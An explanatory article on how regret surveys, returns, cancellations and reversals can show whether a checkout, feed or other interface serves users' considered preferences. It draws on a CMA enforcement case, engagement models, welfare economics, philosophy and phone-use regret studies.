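# Using regret, returns and reversals to judge whether an interface serves its users' considered preferences

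## What regret data are and why clicks are not enough

Regret data are evidence that people wish they had chosen differently on a website, in an app or through an AI assistant. Some of this evidence is verbal, such as a survey answer about last night's scrolling. The rest consists of acts that undo an earlier choice, such as returning a parcel, cancelling a subscription or reverting an AI assistant's edit. Researchers, regulators and product teams collect regret data because clicks, purchases and minutes of use show what people did, but not whether they would stand by it. Some researchers also train ranking systems and AI models on these later judgements.

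A shopper buys a washing machine online. The shop has already added a paid service at checkout, unwrapping the machine and taking the packaging away, and the shopper, who is thinking about delivery dates, pays without removing it. The shop's figures show two sales, and they don't change when she reads the receipt a week later and wishes she had not bought the service. The UK retailer Marks Electrical sold this service in the same way, along with the removal of old appliances. In June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces UK consumer law, ordered the company to repay nearly 40,000 customers an average of £15 each and fined it £720,000.

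The refunds to those 40,000 people don't show how many regretted the charge, because everyone affected gets one automatically and some presumably wanted the old machine gone. The CMA did not need to show regret, because UK law requires express consent to an optional charge, and under the official guidance, *Getting consent for additional charges when selling online*, a customer who leaves a pre-ticked box ticked has not given it. Other evidence is needed to tell how many of these sales the customers would stand by.

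The evaluator wants to know the customer's considered preference, meaning what she would choose, or stand by, when informed, with time to think and free of pressure from the design. Interface design means how a screen sets out a choice, including the wording, the order of the options, the number of steps and any options the designer has preselected. Nobody observes a considered preference directly. In 2014 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) suggested one way of asking for it, which was to require people who bought GAP insurance (which tops up the payout on a written-off car) as an add-on to confirm, in the days after the main purchase, that they wanted it. More often the evaluator has to infer it from what people say and do afterwards. Stated regret is a person's report that they wish they had chosen differently. A reversal is an action that undoes an earlier choice, such as a return,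 a cancellation, an undo, an edit or a withdrawn consent.

Stated regret and reversals can give quite different counts. Alma Economics' *Research into Potentially Harmful Online Choice Architecture* (2024), which the UK government commissioned, had 5,889 people shop on a mock website. Some chose whether to add a one-year protection plan at 5% of the item's price, and others chose between free and express delivery. According to Alma Economics, preselecting the more expensive option made people 60% more likely to take the plan and 70% more likely to take express delivery, though these figures are regression coefficients on a yes-or-no outcome, so they probably mean percentage points. Most participants did not feel bad about their choice, but those who had seen a preselected option were less likely to say they would choose the same again. No participant paid for or received a product, so these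 answers are limited evidence.

The same survey asked about real shopping. In the previous twelve months, 16% of participants had bought at least one item by accident because of a default, and 41% of those had returned it. A count of returns would have missed more than half of these people. Not every default is harmful. Of the 412 defaults that Alma Economics found on 558 shopping sites and apps, 64% pointed to an option that cost the same as the alternatives or less. When a preselected option matches the shopper's considered preference, accepting it without thought saves some time.

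### Regret as a feeling and regret as a calculation

Psychologists treat regret as an unpleasant emotion that depends on thinking. In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) draw on a definition that combines comparison and self-blame, in which a person realises or imagines that things would now be better had she decided differently. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of predicting regretted social media sessions from phone and wearable sensors, treats regret as the user's own later judgement that her actions did not match her intentions.

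In machine learning the same word names a quantity that nobody has to feel. Algorithmic regret is the reward that a learning algorithm loses against the best policy. *Deviation-Based Learning* (2021), a theoretical paper on recommender systems, defines it round by round. In round t the user picks option b(t) and receives the payoff r(b(t)). Had she known everything relevant about conditions at that moment, she would have picked b*(t). The regret of the round is

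reg(t) = r(b*(t)) − r(b(t)),

and cumulative regret is the sum over all rounds. Suppose a navigation app sends a driver down a road that takes 40 minutes while another would have taken 30. The round adds ten minutes of algorithmic regret. If the driver never learns about the faster road, she feels none. The reverse happens too, and for judging interfaces it matters more. If the shop's algorithm counts a completed sale as its reward, the checkout with the preselected unwrapping service scored perfectly on the day the shopper paid.

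In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) measure how far a recommended outing falls short of the best one available to the user, after travel costs, instead of what the platform lost while learning. That is a better target for a recommender, but they compute it for simulated travellers, and it is not evidence of what any actual person wants.

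*Regret in Decision Making* (Connolly and Zeelenberg, 2002) proposed that regret about a decision has two components, one tied to comparing the outcome with the alternatives and one tied to self-blame for having chosen badly. Process regret is regret about how a choice was made, for example in haste or against one's intention. A shopper rushes through checkout, buys a protection plan she never noticed, and is annoyed with herself even though the kettle breaks and the plan pays for a new one. Outcome regret is regret about how a choice turned out. Another shopper reads the terms, sensibly declines the plan, and is sorry when her kettle breaks three months later, even though the screen served her well.

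People do not separate these kinds of regret unless asked. Guo and colleagues found that their 17 Android users most regretted viewing algorithmically recommended content and comments, but the study deliberately left regret undefined, so an answer could express either kind or a mixture. They cite older psychology research which found that people regret their actions more in the short run and their failures to act more in the long run. An end-of-day survey will therefore tend to catch regret about an unwanted purchase and miss regret about not choosing a cheaper plan that was hidden two menus down.

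### Why more use can go with less value

The shop's desire for the £15 may explain the washing-machine case, but an operator doesn't have to be greedy to fail its users. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, assume a platform that cares only about its users and argue that it can still go wrong by watching what they do and giving them more of it. A kind host can make the same mistake by refilling a bowl of crisps because a guest has emptied it.

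The user in their model scrolls through a stream of items and has two systems for deciding whether to go on. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to the item in front of it. System 2 deliberates and looks ahead, and the model takes its preferences to be the user's actual ones. Four quantities describe the situation:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as system 2 is still interested.
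- W is the value of whatever else the user could have been doing in the time that one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 wants to continue. Kleinberg and colleagues call it the span of the content.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. They call it moreishness.

A session begins with the items that system 2 wants. There are 1/(1 − q) of them on average, and each brings a net gain of v̄ − W. Then system 2 has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to catch system 1. Until that happens she consumes, on average, another p/(1 − p) items, which give her nothing and cost her W apiece. Expected utility S and expected session length T are therefore

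S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

System 2 foresees all this, so if S would be negative, the user does not open the app, and S and T are both zero. The operator sees T but not S.

Moreishness enters the two formulas with opposite signs, and that is where the trouble starts. Set v̄ = 3 and W = 1:

| Content | p | q | Session length T | Utility S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
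| Starting point | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| More moreish still | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| The most the user will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Not moreish, but interesting for longer | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |

Sessions of five items appear twice, once with a utility of 1 and once with a utility of 10, and the operator cannot tell them apart by length alone. An operator who keeps raising p sees session length rise steadily from two items to six. Raising p one step further makes S negative, and the user quits altogether, with no earlier sign of trouble in the engagement data. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only p varies, the content that maximises engagement leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero.

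Moreish content isn't always bad, since the content that hooks people is often also the content they enjoy. Suppose an item's value rises with its moreishness, so that v̄ = 3 + p, and q stays at 0.5. Utility now climbs at first, from 4 to a peak of about 4.2 near p = 0.29, and over this range more engagement means a happier user. After the peak, utility falls while engagement keeps growing until p reaches about 0.85, where utility is back to zero. An experiment that measures only time spent would show it rising on both sides of the peak.

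Maximising engagement can also leave users worse off when no impulse is involved. Suppose someone wants to fix a tap. A short video with v̄ = 3 and q = 0.5 gives two items and a utility of 4. A padded series with v̄ = 1.5 and q = 0.75 gives four items and a utility of 2, so engagement doubles while the benefit halves. According to the paper's first characterisation theorem, whenever the engagement-maximising content is strictly worse for the user than the best available, it has either higher moreishness or a longer span together with lower value.

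When do engagement and utility agree? Roughly, when nothing on offer is very moreish and everything has about the same value. If p never exceeds a and average values all lie within b of some v₀, then chasing engagement costs the user at most

2b × T* + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a),

where T* is the session length under the content that is best for her. With a = 0.05, b = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and T* = 5, the loss is at most about 1.2, against a best utility of about 10. An operator in that position can follow its engagement figures with a fairly clear conscience. The catch is that a and b are facts about the content which the engagement figures do not reveal.

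The user wanted 1/(1 − q) items and consumed p/(1 − p) more, so if people later report how long they had meant to stay, the difference between that and their actual stay gives an estimate of p. A satisfaction survey after each session also helps, because utility eventually falls with session length when p exceeds q and eventually rises when q exceeds p. But Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising regretted use, because it is zero when the user stays away, and in the example where value rises with moreishness, the best feed still leaves her with some unwanted items.

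The paper is purely theoretical, and it assumes that users form no habits and can predict, on average, what a visit will bring them. Its most contestable step is to treat system 2's preferences as the user's real ones by definition. Someone might say that an evening of silly videos was a real pleasure and that the self who disapproves the next morning is a killjoy. Relying on considered preferences favours the reflective self in much the same way, which is one reason to ask people what they stand by instead of assuming they should regret their fun. The narrower result seems hard to escape. If people sometimes continue without deciding to, their behaviour inside a session cannot show how often they do so. Kleinberg and colleagues model autoplay as a feature that raises p, and a preselected box at a checkout plausibly works in a similar way, since the sale goes through unless the shopper stops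 to think.

### Four kinds of signal

Behaviour outside the session is more informative. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest watching how many people come at all, and whether they leave as soon as the feed shows them a prompt to take a break. Reversals are behaviour of this sort because the person acts again after the moment of choice. However, a reversal has a hassle cost, which is the time, effort and money it takes, so a person who regrets a £15 service may sensibly decide that getting the £15 back is not worth a phone call.

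Some choices cannot be reversed. Uğurel and Yabe point out that a buyer can often return goods for a refund, but a traveller cannot recover the time spent getting to a disappointing restaurant. Time spent scrolling a feed cannot be recovered either, so evaluators of feeds depend heavily on asking users whether they regret it.

| Signal | Who produces it | When | Cost to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
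| Survey answer | A user whom the evaluator asks and who agrees to reply | Whenever the evaluator asks, from seconds to months after the choice | A little time and attention; the answer undoes nothing |
| Return | A buyer who still has the goods | Usually days or weeks after delivery, while the shop accepts returns | Repacking, a trip or a collection, sometimes postage or a fee, and the wait for a refund |
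| Cancellation | A subscriber or account holder | Any time after sign-up, for instance when a renewal charge appears | Finding the way out, sitting through offers to stay, losing access, sometimes a fee |
| Undone action | A user who notices the change and is able to reverse it | Seconds to days later, for as long as the earlier version survives | From one keystroke to hours of repair; some actions, such as a payment to a stranger, may be beyond undoing |

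## When later regret shows that a choice was not what the person wanted

Every signal in the table comes after the choice, and regret and reversals contradict it. An evaluator will conclude that the shop served the washing-machine buyer if they trust her decision at the checkout, but not if they trust her regret a week later. Finding more customers with regrets does not settle which to trust, because someone who trusts the original decision can always reply that those customers changed their minds.

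The evaluator has to decide whose judgement counts, and why. Some economists trust people's choices in general but discard those made when the options were presented misleadingly. Others ask whether people are better off in their own judgement, and some philosophers doubt that a later self has any special authority over an earlier one.

### Setting aside choices made under a misleading presentation

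Standard economics infers what people prefer from what they choose. That works as long as people choose the same thing however a screen presents the options. Bernheim and Rangel (2007), in *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics*, use the term "ancillary conditions" for features of a situation that may change what someone picks without changing what is on offer, such as a pre-ticked box. Standard economics assumes these features make no difference, but behavioural economists have found many examples where they do.

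*Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), by the same two economists, proposes a stricter test. A person unambiguously chooses x over y, written x P* y, if she never chooses y when x is available. Suppose a shopper is offered the same protection plan on three screens, one with the box ticked, one with it empty, and one that makes her answer yes or no. If she declines the plan on all three, she unambiguously chooses to go without it. If she takes it only when the box is ticked, P* does not rank the two options. Under weak assumptions, P* has no cycles, and any welfare criterion that draws finer distinctions sometimes overrules a choice.

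But P* gives no ranking for the very shoppers the evaluator worries about. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow refinements, which drop a choice when there is good reason to think that the person misunderstood her options. If the shopper mistook the ticked box for part of the delivery charge, the evaluator sets that choice aside, and her choices on the other two screens show that she prefers to go without the plan.

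On this view, the shopper's regret does not outrank her purchase. It is a clue that something may have gone wrong at the checkout, but it needs other evidence to support it. An evaluator who discards the purchase only because she regretted it has assumed what he set out to show. It would be better to find out whether she noticed the box or can say what the plan covers. Bernheim argues that measuring well-being directly, instead of relying on choices, also raises serious conceptual difficulties.

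### "As judged by themselves"

In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend designs that steer people without forbidding anything, provided the designs make people better off "as judged by themselves". A survey seems like a natural way to apply this standard, but the standard doesn't specify when people should judge.

*'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'* (Sunstein, 2017) distinguishes several situations. Sometimes people already know what they want and the design helps them find it, as when a shopper is looking for the cheapest delivery. Sometimes they have trouble with self-control, like someone who means to stop scrolling at eleven and is still scrolling at midnight. In both situations the evaluator can compare the later judgement with one from before the choice. If the scroller planned to stop at eleven and wishes the next morning that she had, her earlier and later judgements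 agree, and only what she did in the hour between conflicts with them. The evaluator can then count her regret without assuming that later judgements are more reliable than earlier ones.

The remaining, harder case is a person who would be content with whichever option they started with. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, whose health insurance starts automatically with a cheap Bronze plan. She prefers Bronze and has no interest in switching. If she had started with a more expensive plan, she would have been just as content with it. Sunstein accepts that in such cases the standard cannot identify a single best design without further work.

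The economist Robert Sugden considers this more than a minor gap. In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* he argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of their phrase. The first covers many nudges but does not rule out paternalism. The second requires that people really want to make the choice they are steered towards, which he thinks is true much less often than Thaler and Sunstein suppose. Sunstein disputed this criticism, and Sugden (2017) defended it. According to the outline *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019), his central point is that preferences that depend on context cannot be used to decide which context to adopt.

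Sugden's point implies that a low regret rate under one design is only weak evidence in its favor, and that a gap between two designs is better evidence. Suppose an insurer finds that 3% of the people it enrolled in Bronze regret their plan, and a second survey finds the same rate among the people it enrolled in Gold. Both groups have settled into what they were given, so the surveys give no reason to prefer either default. If 20% of the Gold group regretted their plan, the evaluator would have some reason to prefer Bronze.

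### Whether the later self knows better

The later self knows more because she has seen the receipt, used the product and lived with the result, but deferring to her can still be a mistake. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, shows that this can happen even when the later attitude is perfectly reasonable. In a harmless case, Harman is deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film, predicts that tomorrow she will be glad if she worked, and concludes that she should work. A fourteen-year-old who is considering having a child could correctly predict that she would love it and be glad she had it, but it would plainly be wrong to conclude, by the same reasoning, that she should conceive now.

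Harman traces the error to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. It holds that if a person reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer something, and that she will then be no less able to know the facts or weigh them, she should prefer it now. A similar principle for beliefs has some appeal, because a belief is always meant to be true and the truth does not change. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change. The young mother reasonably prefers her life as it is because she loves a particular child, and she did not have that particular child to love before conceiving.

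One might answer that the girl would also be glad if she waited, so the two predictions cancel out. Harman agrees that this exposes a problem but denies that it explains the problem. People tend to say that someone who would be glad either way can't go wrong, but a fourteen-year-old clearly can make the wrong choice.

Asking which choice would leave a person gladder doesn't help either. Harman describes a mother of four who can barely support her family and knows that a fifth child would leave them considerably worse off. She will be mildly glad of her prudence if she doesn't have the child, but intensely glad if she does, because she will love it, so a satisfaction survey would favour having the child.

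The encyclopedia entry *Transformative Experience* defines a transformative experience as one that changes both what a person knows and what she most cares about. In *The Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it and sincerely say that it is wonderful, but they are judging with a vampire's tastes. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that the "as judged by themselves" standard can fail to give an answer for life-changing decisions, because people might be happy either way. They think that a criterion based on welfare may settle some of these cases, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared.

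A designer also makes the choice for somebody else. Howard (2015) argues in *Transforming Others* that "you'll be glad I did it" has limits as a justification for such decisions, especially where the decision may change who the other person becomes. Suppose a misleading invitation draws someone into an online game, and she meets her closest friends there. She is glad she joined, and reasonably so, but the invitation was still misleading.

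There are good replies to these objections. Harman herself thinks that expecting to be glad of a choice is usually a sound reason to make it, though other facts can defeat that reason. In her example of working on her paper, she is glad the next day because working was the better choice. The defeating facts she lists include misleading evidence, an unreasonable attitude, love for someone, and an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. The last two rarely apply to a purchase like a £15 unwrapping service. Sunstein and Paul (2024), in *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony*, give the usual argument for deferring to people, that they may be uniquely placed to know whether a choice made them better off. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, holds that the reasons a person will have later sometimes carry authority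 now.

Harman's counterexamples also concern people who are glad, and regret may be different. She asks whether people could reasonably wish they had not done something that was best in every way they should care about. She considers torture as a possible example, but finds no clear case and leaves the question open. None of her examples counts against a more demanding principle, that people should take an option if they would be glad to have taken it and would regret having passed it up. An evaluator can apply a similar test across customers by checking whether those who ended up with the service regret it and similar customers who ended up without it are content.

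The sceptics are right that a judgement has no extra authority just because it came later. The shopper's second opinion deserves more weight than her first only if she now understands what she bought, has had time to think, or is no longer in the middle of checking out. The evaluator has to check that at least one of these is true.

### Experiments in which people revise their choices

Two laboratory experiments come close to isolating this kind of later judgment. In both, people reconsidered their choices before seeing any outcome, so bad luck could not have turned them against what they had chosen.

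In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) studied 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They first showed participants rules of consistent choice, such as the rule that someone who picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C. Participants could have the experimenters apply a rule to a choice for them, with real money at stake, or choose for themselves. About 85% wanted the rules. Each rule also had an intentionally unappealing opposite, such as picking C over A in the same situation, and only about 10% wanted these opposites.

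Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected choices that were likely to make people break the rules. Endorsing a rule evidently did not help people follow it. Those who had endorsed a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not endorsed it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Finally, each participant saw every rule she had endorsed and broken next to the choices that broke it. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing.

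| What participants did | Sensible rules (468 conflicts) | Opposite rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule and kept their choices | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict in place | 37% | 33% |
| Did both, or made changes that still broke the rule | 3% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck count a choice as a mistake if the person would not keep it once she understood the rule and what it implied. By that definition, nearly half of the conflicts with sensible rules came from mistaken choices. The third who changed nothing are harder to interpret. Some may have been tired, since participants left 31% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last. That gap could be chance, but in a version that charged people $1 to choose for themselves, and so led to more revising, the share left alone rose from 33% to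 65%. An evaluator should be slow to treat a choice as endorsed just because the person did not undo it.

An online version with 500 participants tested a single, fairly complicated rule about mixing lotteries. Here, however, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts and to fit its opposite just as often. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this partly to noisier answers from a less attentive group. If so, a change of mind in a quick online survey may reflect little more than the suggestion on the screen. This is a reason for caution with shops' customer surveys, which are also run online.

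In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) used placebos to test whether people change their answers simply because they are asked to reconsider. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investment choices, showing each student the same gamble in several formats. If a student chose differently in two formats, the screen showed her both answers and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. About half the time, it showed her a placebo, which was a pair of answers that already agreed. Students who took part in both rounds of the study revised 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs towards consistency but changed only 1.9% of the placebos, so the invitation to reconsider was not enough by itself to make people change their answers.

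For the 237 students who came back two to four weeks later, the share of possible inconsistencies fell from 22.4% at the start of the first round to 8.4% at the end of the second. When asked why they had revised, they most often said that they had made a mistake at first (45.7%) or that answering the questions had changed what they wanted (38.4%). Only the first reason clearly describes an error, because the second might mean either that the student had discovered her preference or that the experiment had given her a new one.

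The return visit partly tests whether students were tidying up their answers to please the experimenters. If they were, the tidied answers would not necessarily have matched from one visit to the next. Across the two visits, 68.1% of first answers matched, compared with 72.2% of final ones. This small increase suggests that reconsidering moved students towards preferences they still held a few weeks later. The overall estimates showed no clear change in risk aversion after students reconsidered, and a simpler count showed a slight shift towards riskier options.

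One inconsistency was about as common at the end (14.2%) as at the start (13.9%). Students chose differently after turning down a safe investment than when they faced the same decision without having turned anything down. An earlier version of the paper called this exception "related to regret", which seems fair, since the two situations differ in what the student has given up. People may care about that on reflection too, in which case correcting them would be a mistake.

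*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) gives a general version of this rival reading, in which people may regard their own axiom violations as rational and keep them on purpose. Nielsen and Rehbeck themselves cite a 1974 experiment in which Slovic and Tversky explained such violations to participants, few of whom revised their choices. Benjamin and colleagues name pressure to please the experimenter as the central limitation of all these methods.

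An evaluator could use the same design to test a checkout. Some time before the sale, the evaluator would ask customers whether they agree with a rule such as "I only want to pay for extras that I asked for." After the sale, customers would see the rule next to their receipt and could cancel an extra, drop the rule or change nothing. Some receipts should not conflict with the rule, as a placebo. A customer who cancels an extra is correcting the purchase by a standard she accepted beforehand.

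### Regret without a mistake

Outside the laboratory people usually do see the outcome before anyone asks them about regret. Suppose a traveller can buy a flexible ticket or a non-refundable one that costs $100 less. She knows that there is a 5% chance that she will have to cancel, in which case the cheaper ticket loses her $400. Her average gain from buying it is

$100 − 0.05 × $400 = $80.

Suppose 1,000 travellers who can afford to lose $300 each buy a ticket, and 950 end up $100 ahead while 50 end up $300 behind. Buying was the right choice for all of them, but the 50 who lost money may all say they regret it. The false-regret rate is the share of choices in line with people's considered preferences that they nevertheless report regretting. If all 50 report regret, the rate is 5%.

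Harman distinguishes two kinds of regret. A person may prefer, all things considered, that she had acted otherwise, or she may only recognise that the other option had some merit. The traveller who cancels may well feel the stronger kind, and reasonably so, because she now knows that she needed the flexible ticket, though she could not have known this when she paid.

A designer who set out to minimise regret would harm these travellers. He could hide the cheap ticket three menus down, so that all 1,000 bought the flexible one. Hardly anyone regrets paying for flexibility they didn't need, so regret might fall to almost nothing, but the travellers would be $80,000 worse off in total.

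The same regret could be a fair complaint if the customers or the screen were different. The cheap ticket is worse on average than the flexible one once the chance of cancelling passes 25%. Someone with a 40% chance of being refused a visa loses $60 on average by buying it. If she bought it because the page hid the refund terms, she made a poor choice given her chances at the time, and she can say so even if she gets the visa. A traveller who could not cover a $300 loss might sensibly prefer the flexible ticket even with a 5% chance of cancelling.

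### When regret counts against a design

Regret is good evidence against a design when four conditions hold.

1. The person is informed. She knows the terms and the odds that she could have known when she chose, and she can set aside how things turned out. Surveys rarely manage this fully, so the evaluator may also need a statistical correction for luck.
2. Her judgement is stable. She would say much the same in two weeks' time, in a different mood, and the system under evaluation has not talked her into it.
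3. It is process regret, about the way the choice was made, and she would feel it even if the result had been fine.
4. The design contributed. Somebody who buys in a hurry because her train is leaving might regret the purchase on any screen.

| Case | Does the regret count against the design? |
|---|---|
| A shopper never noticed the ticked box for unwrapping, and says a week later and again a month later that she didn't want it | Yes, if fewer shoppers like her buy the service when the box starts empty |
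| A traveller read the refund terms, took the 5% risk and had to cancel | No; she regrets the outcome |
| A traveller with a doubtful visa did not see the refund terms because the page hid them | Yes, whether or not she gets the visa |
| Someone meant to stop scrolling at eleven, went on until midnight because the next video kept starting, and wishes she had stopped | Probably; the evaluator still has to check that she stops earlier without autoplay |
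| Mary is content with whichever health plan she started on | There is no regret to count, and its absence does not vindicate the default |

An evaluator can learn about the first three conditions by asking a single customer, but not about the fourth, because the customer cannot know what she would have done on a screen she never saw.

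## Asking people what they regret

The simplest way to learn whether a customer regrets a purchase is to ask her. A shop first has to decide which purchases to ask about, when to ask, how to word the question, whether one question is enough, and how to match each answer to the screen the customer used.

Phones are a good place to study these decisions because one person makes dozens of small choices on them every day. Three studies each followed Android users for a week. *Reflect, not Regret* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2021) traced regret to individual features of four apps. Guo and colleagues compared people's answers with screenshots of what they had been looking at, and *Before You Scroll Again* compared people's answers with phone logs and smartwatch readings.

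| | Cho and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | *Before You Scroll Again* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29, nearly all students, aged 19–27 | 17 in the US, aged 18–54 | 21, mostly undergraduates, aged 18–33 |
| Sessions rated | 4,069 | 3,946 | 1,445 |
| When people answered | Within five minutes of the session | After a reminder at 8 PM | Within an hour of the session |
| Regret question | Select the features you regret using | Agree or disagree that you feel regret (1–7) | Rate your regret (1–7) |
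| Intention | Discussed in interviews at the end | Asked on opening the app | Asked afterwards, together with regret |
| Log | Which feature was open | A screenshot every five seconds | Which app was open, plus heart rate and movement |

### Choosing which events to ask about

Cho and colleagues logged 18,263 sessions in a week, about 90 per person per day, which is more than anyone would answer questions about. A simple random sample would have been mostly glances and short chat replies, so they sorted sessions by app, length and three-hour period of the day. Within each combination, the phone displayed a question at most once, with a 50% chance.

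Participants regretted at least part of 26.5% of the sessions they answered about. This is not the share of all sessions that they regretted, because the sampling favoured long sessions and the less popular apps. The messaging app KakaoTalk had 57% of the sessions but only 46% of the answers, and people regretted using it least. Weighting each app's regret rate by its actual number of sessions removes that part of the distortion:

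(3,540 × 41.9% + 1,880 × 33.2% + 2,366 × 22.0% + 10,477 × 18.1%) / 18,263 ≈ 24.8%,

where the four terms stand for Instagram, Facebook, YouTube and KakaoTalk. Correcting for session length as well might move the figure further.

Researchers can generally correct for uneven sampling by weighting each answer in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. Guo and colleagues never sampled a session within 10 minutes of the last one sampled, and always sampled the next one after 120 minutes. In between, the chance rose steadily and was (t − 10)/110 at t minutes after the last sample. A session at 21 minutes had a 10% chance, so it should count ten times as much as one at 120 minutes. Without these weights, a burst of checking counts for too little. That could matter because some of Cho and colleagues' participants particularly regretted reopening a feed they had seen minutes earlier and finding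 nothing new.

A shop can use the same method, for example by surveying everyone who bought the unwrapping service and one in twenty of those who declined it, and counting each decliner's answer twenty times. It should include the decliners because they may be at least as content as the buyers.

More sessions per person is a poor substitute for more people. In *Before You Scroll Again*, lasting differences between participants accounted for about 20% of the variation in regret, and the average participant rated 68.8 sessions. For estimating average regret, a standard approximation gives the equivalent number of unrelated sessions as

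1,445 / (1 + 67.8 × 0.201) ≈ 99.

Doubling the number of ratings per person would raise the effective sample size only from about 99 to about 102, while doubling the number of people would raise it to about 198. Even 99 is an overestimate, because one participant supplied 17% of the sessions. The similarity of each person's ratings reduces precision less when comparing sessions from the same person.

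### When to ask

Cho and colleagues wanted to measure immediate regret, so their prompt appeared as soon as a session ended and vanished after five minutes. Guo and colleagues waited until the evening to ask, partly to avoid interrupting people and partly to give them time to reflect.

Asking right after a session and asking later both have merit. Right after a session, people remember it well but may not have felt its consequences. One of Cho and colleagues' participants regretted using her phone at night because it left her five and a half hours to sleep. By the next afternoon, someone in her position knows more about the effects of the short night, but she also knows how the rest of the day went, so hindsight is more likely to affect her answer.

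A short delay before asking probably makes little difference to reported regret. *Before You Scroll Again* discarded answers that came more than an hour late and found a correlation of −0.01 between delay and regret. The result doesn't cover delays of days or weeks.

An evaluator who sends the survey at 8 PM also has to include later sessions in the next day's survey, or lose some of the most informative ones. In the same study, regret on the seven-point scale was about 0.3 points higher for sessions between midnight and 10 AM than at other times, after adjusting for session length. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.58.

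The useful times to ask customers whether they regret a purchase are just after they have learned something about it, such as when the goods arrive, when the first bill comes, or after a few weeks of use. Asking one random group after a week and another after a month would show whether the regret rate depends on when customers are asked. Asking some customers both times would show whether individuals change their answers.

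Asking people whether they regret a choice can change what they do. A customer asked whether she regrets buying insurance may cancel it. Cho and colleagues limited their prompts partly for this reason, and several of their participants said seeing how long they had spent on each feature made them want to cut down. A shop that also tracks returns or cancellations should therefore leave a random group of customers unasked.

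### Wording the question

Guo and colleagues asked people how much they agreed with the statement "I feel regret about this phone use session." The statement is short and clear, but it mixes process regret with outcome regret.

Researchers can ask people about process regret directly. *Reviewing next of kin regrets in surgical decision-making* describes a questionnaire that asked relatives of surgical patients whether they wished the patient had taken more time over her treatment decision. A shop could likewise ask customers whether they wish they had taken more time before paying, and whether they would buy the service again knowing only what they could have known then. It should first ask which extras they bought, since a customer who does not know about the unwrapping service cannot regret it yet.

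The answer format also affects how much regret people report. Cho and colleagues showed people a timeline of the features they had just used and had them select any they regretted. Selecting nothing is the quickest answer, so this format may miss mild regret. A seven-point scale can record mild regret, but people who are unsure or in a hurry can choose the midpoint, which was the most common answer in *Before You Scroll Again*. These differences make regret rates hard to compare across studies. The 2026 study classed 34% of sessions as regretted, but it counted only sessions whose regret rating was above the participant's own median, which can never be more than half of them.

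Questions about satisfaction or meaning cannot replace questions about regret. In the same study, the correlation between regret and how meaningful a session felt was only −0.18. People evidently regret some sessions they found meaningful and do not regret many they found meaningless.

### One question or five

Medical researchers usually want to know about a single large decision, such as whether to have an operation, and can ask more than one question about it. According to *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers* (2026), the most widely used measure of regret about healthcare decisions is the Decision Regret Scale, which Brehaut and colleagues developed in 2003. Respondents rate each of its five statements from 1 ("strongly agree") to 5 ("strongly disagree").

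*More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* sets out the scoring. For the three favourable statements, an answer a is worth 25(a − 1) points. For the two unfavourable ones the scoring runs the other way, so the answer is worth 25(5 − a). The average of the five is the person's score, from 0 for no regret to 100. The washing-machine buyer might answer like this:

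| Statement, in short | Her answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| The decision was right | Disagree | 75 |
| I regret the choice | Agree | 75 |
| I would choose the same again | Strongly disagree | 100 |
| The choice did me a lot of harm | Strongly disagree | 0 |
| The decision was wise | Disagree | 75 |

Her score is 325/5 = 65. Without the statement about harm, it would be 81. She lost only £15, which did her no great harm, so her answer to that statement lowers her score. An evaluator of checkouts may want to report this statement separately, because it concerns how the choice turned out.

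*Assessing decision regret in caregivers of deceased German people with cancer* explains that two statements are worded unfavourably to protect against people who agree with whatever they read. Someone who answers "agree" to all five statements scores 45, near the middle, whereas the same habit would always register as regret on Guo and colleagues' single statement. The paper also reports that the scale's correlations with satisfaction with the decision ranged from −0.40 to −0.67 in the original validation, so the two overlap but are not the same.

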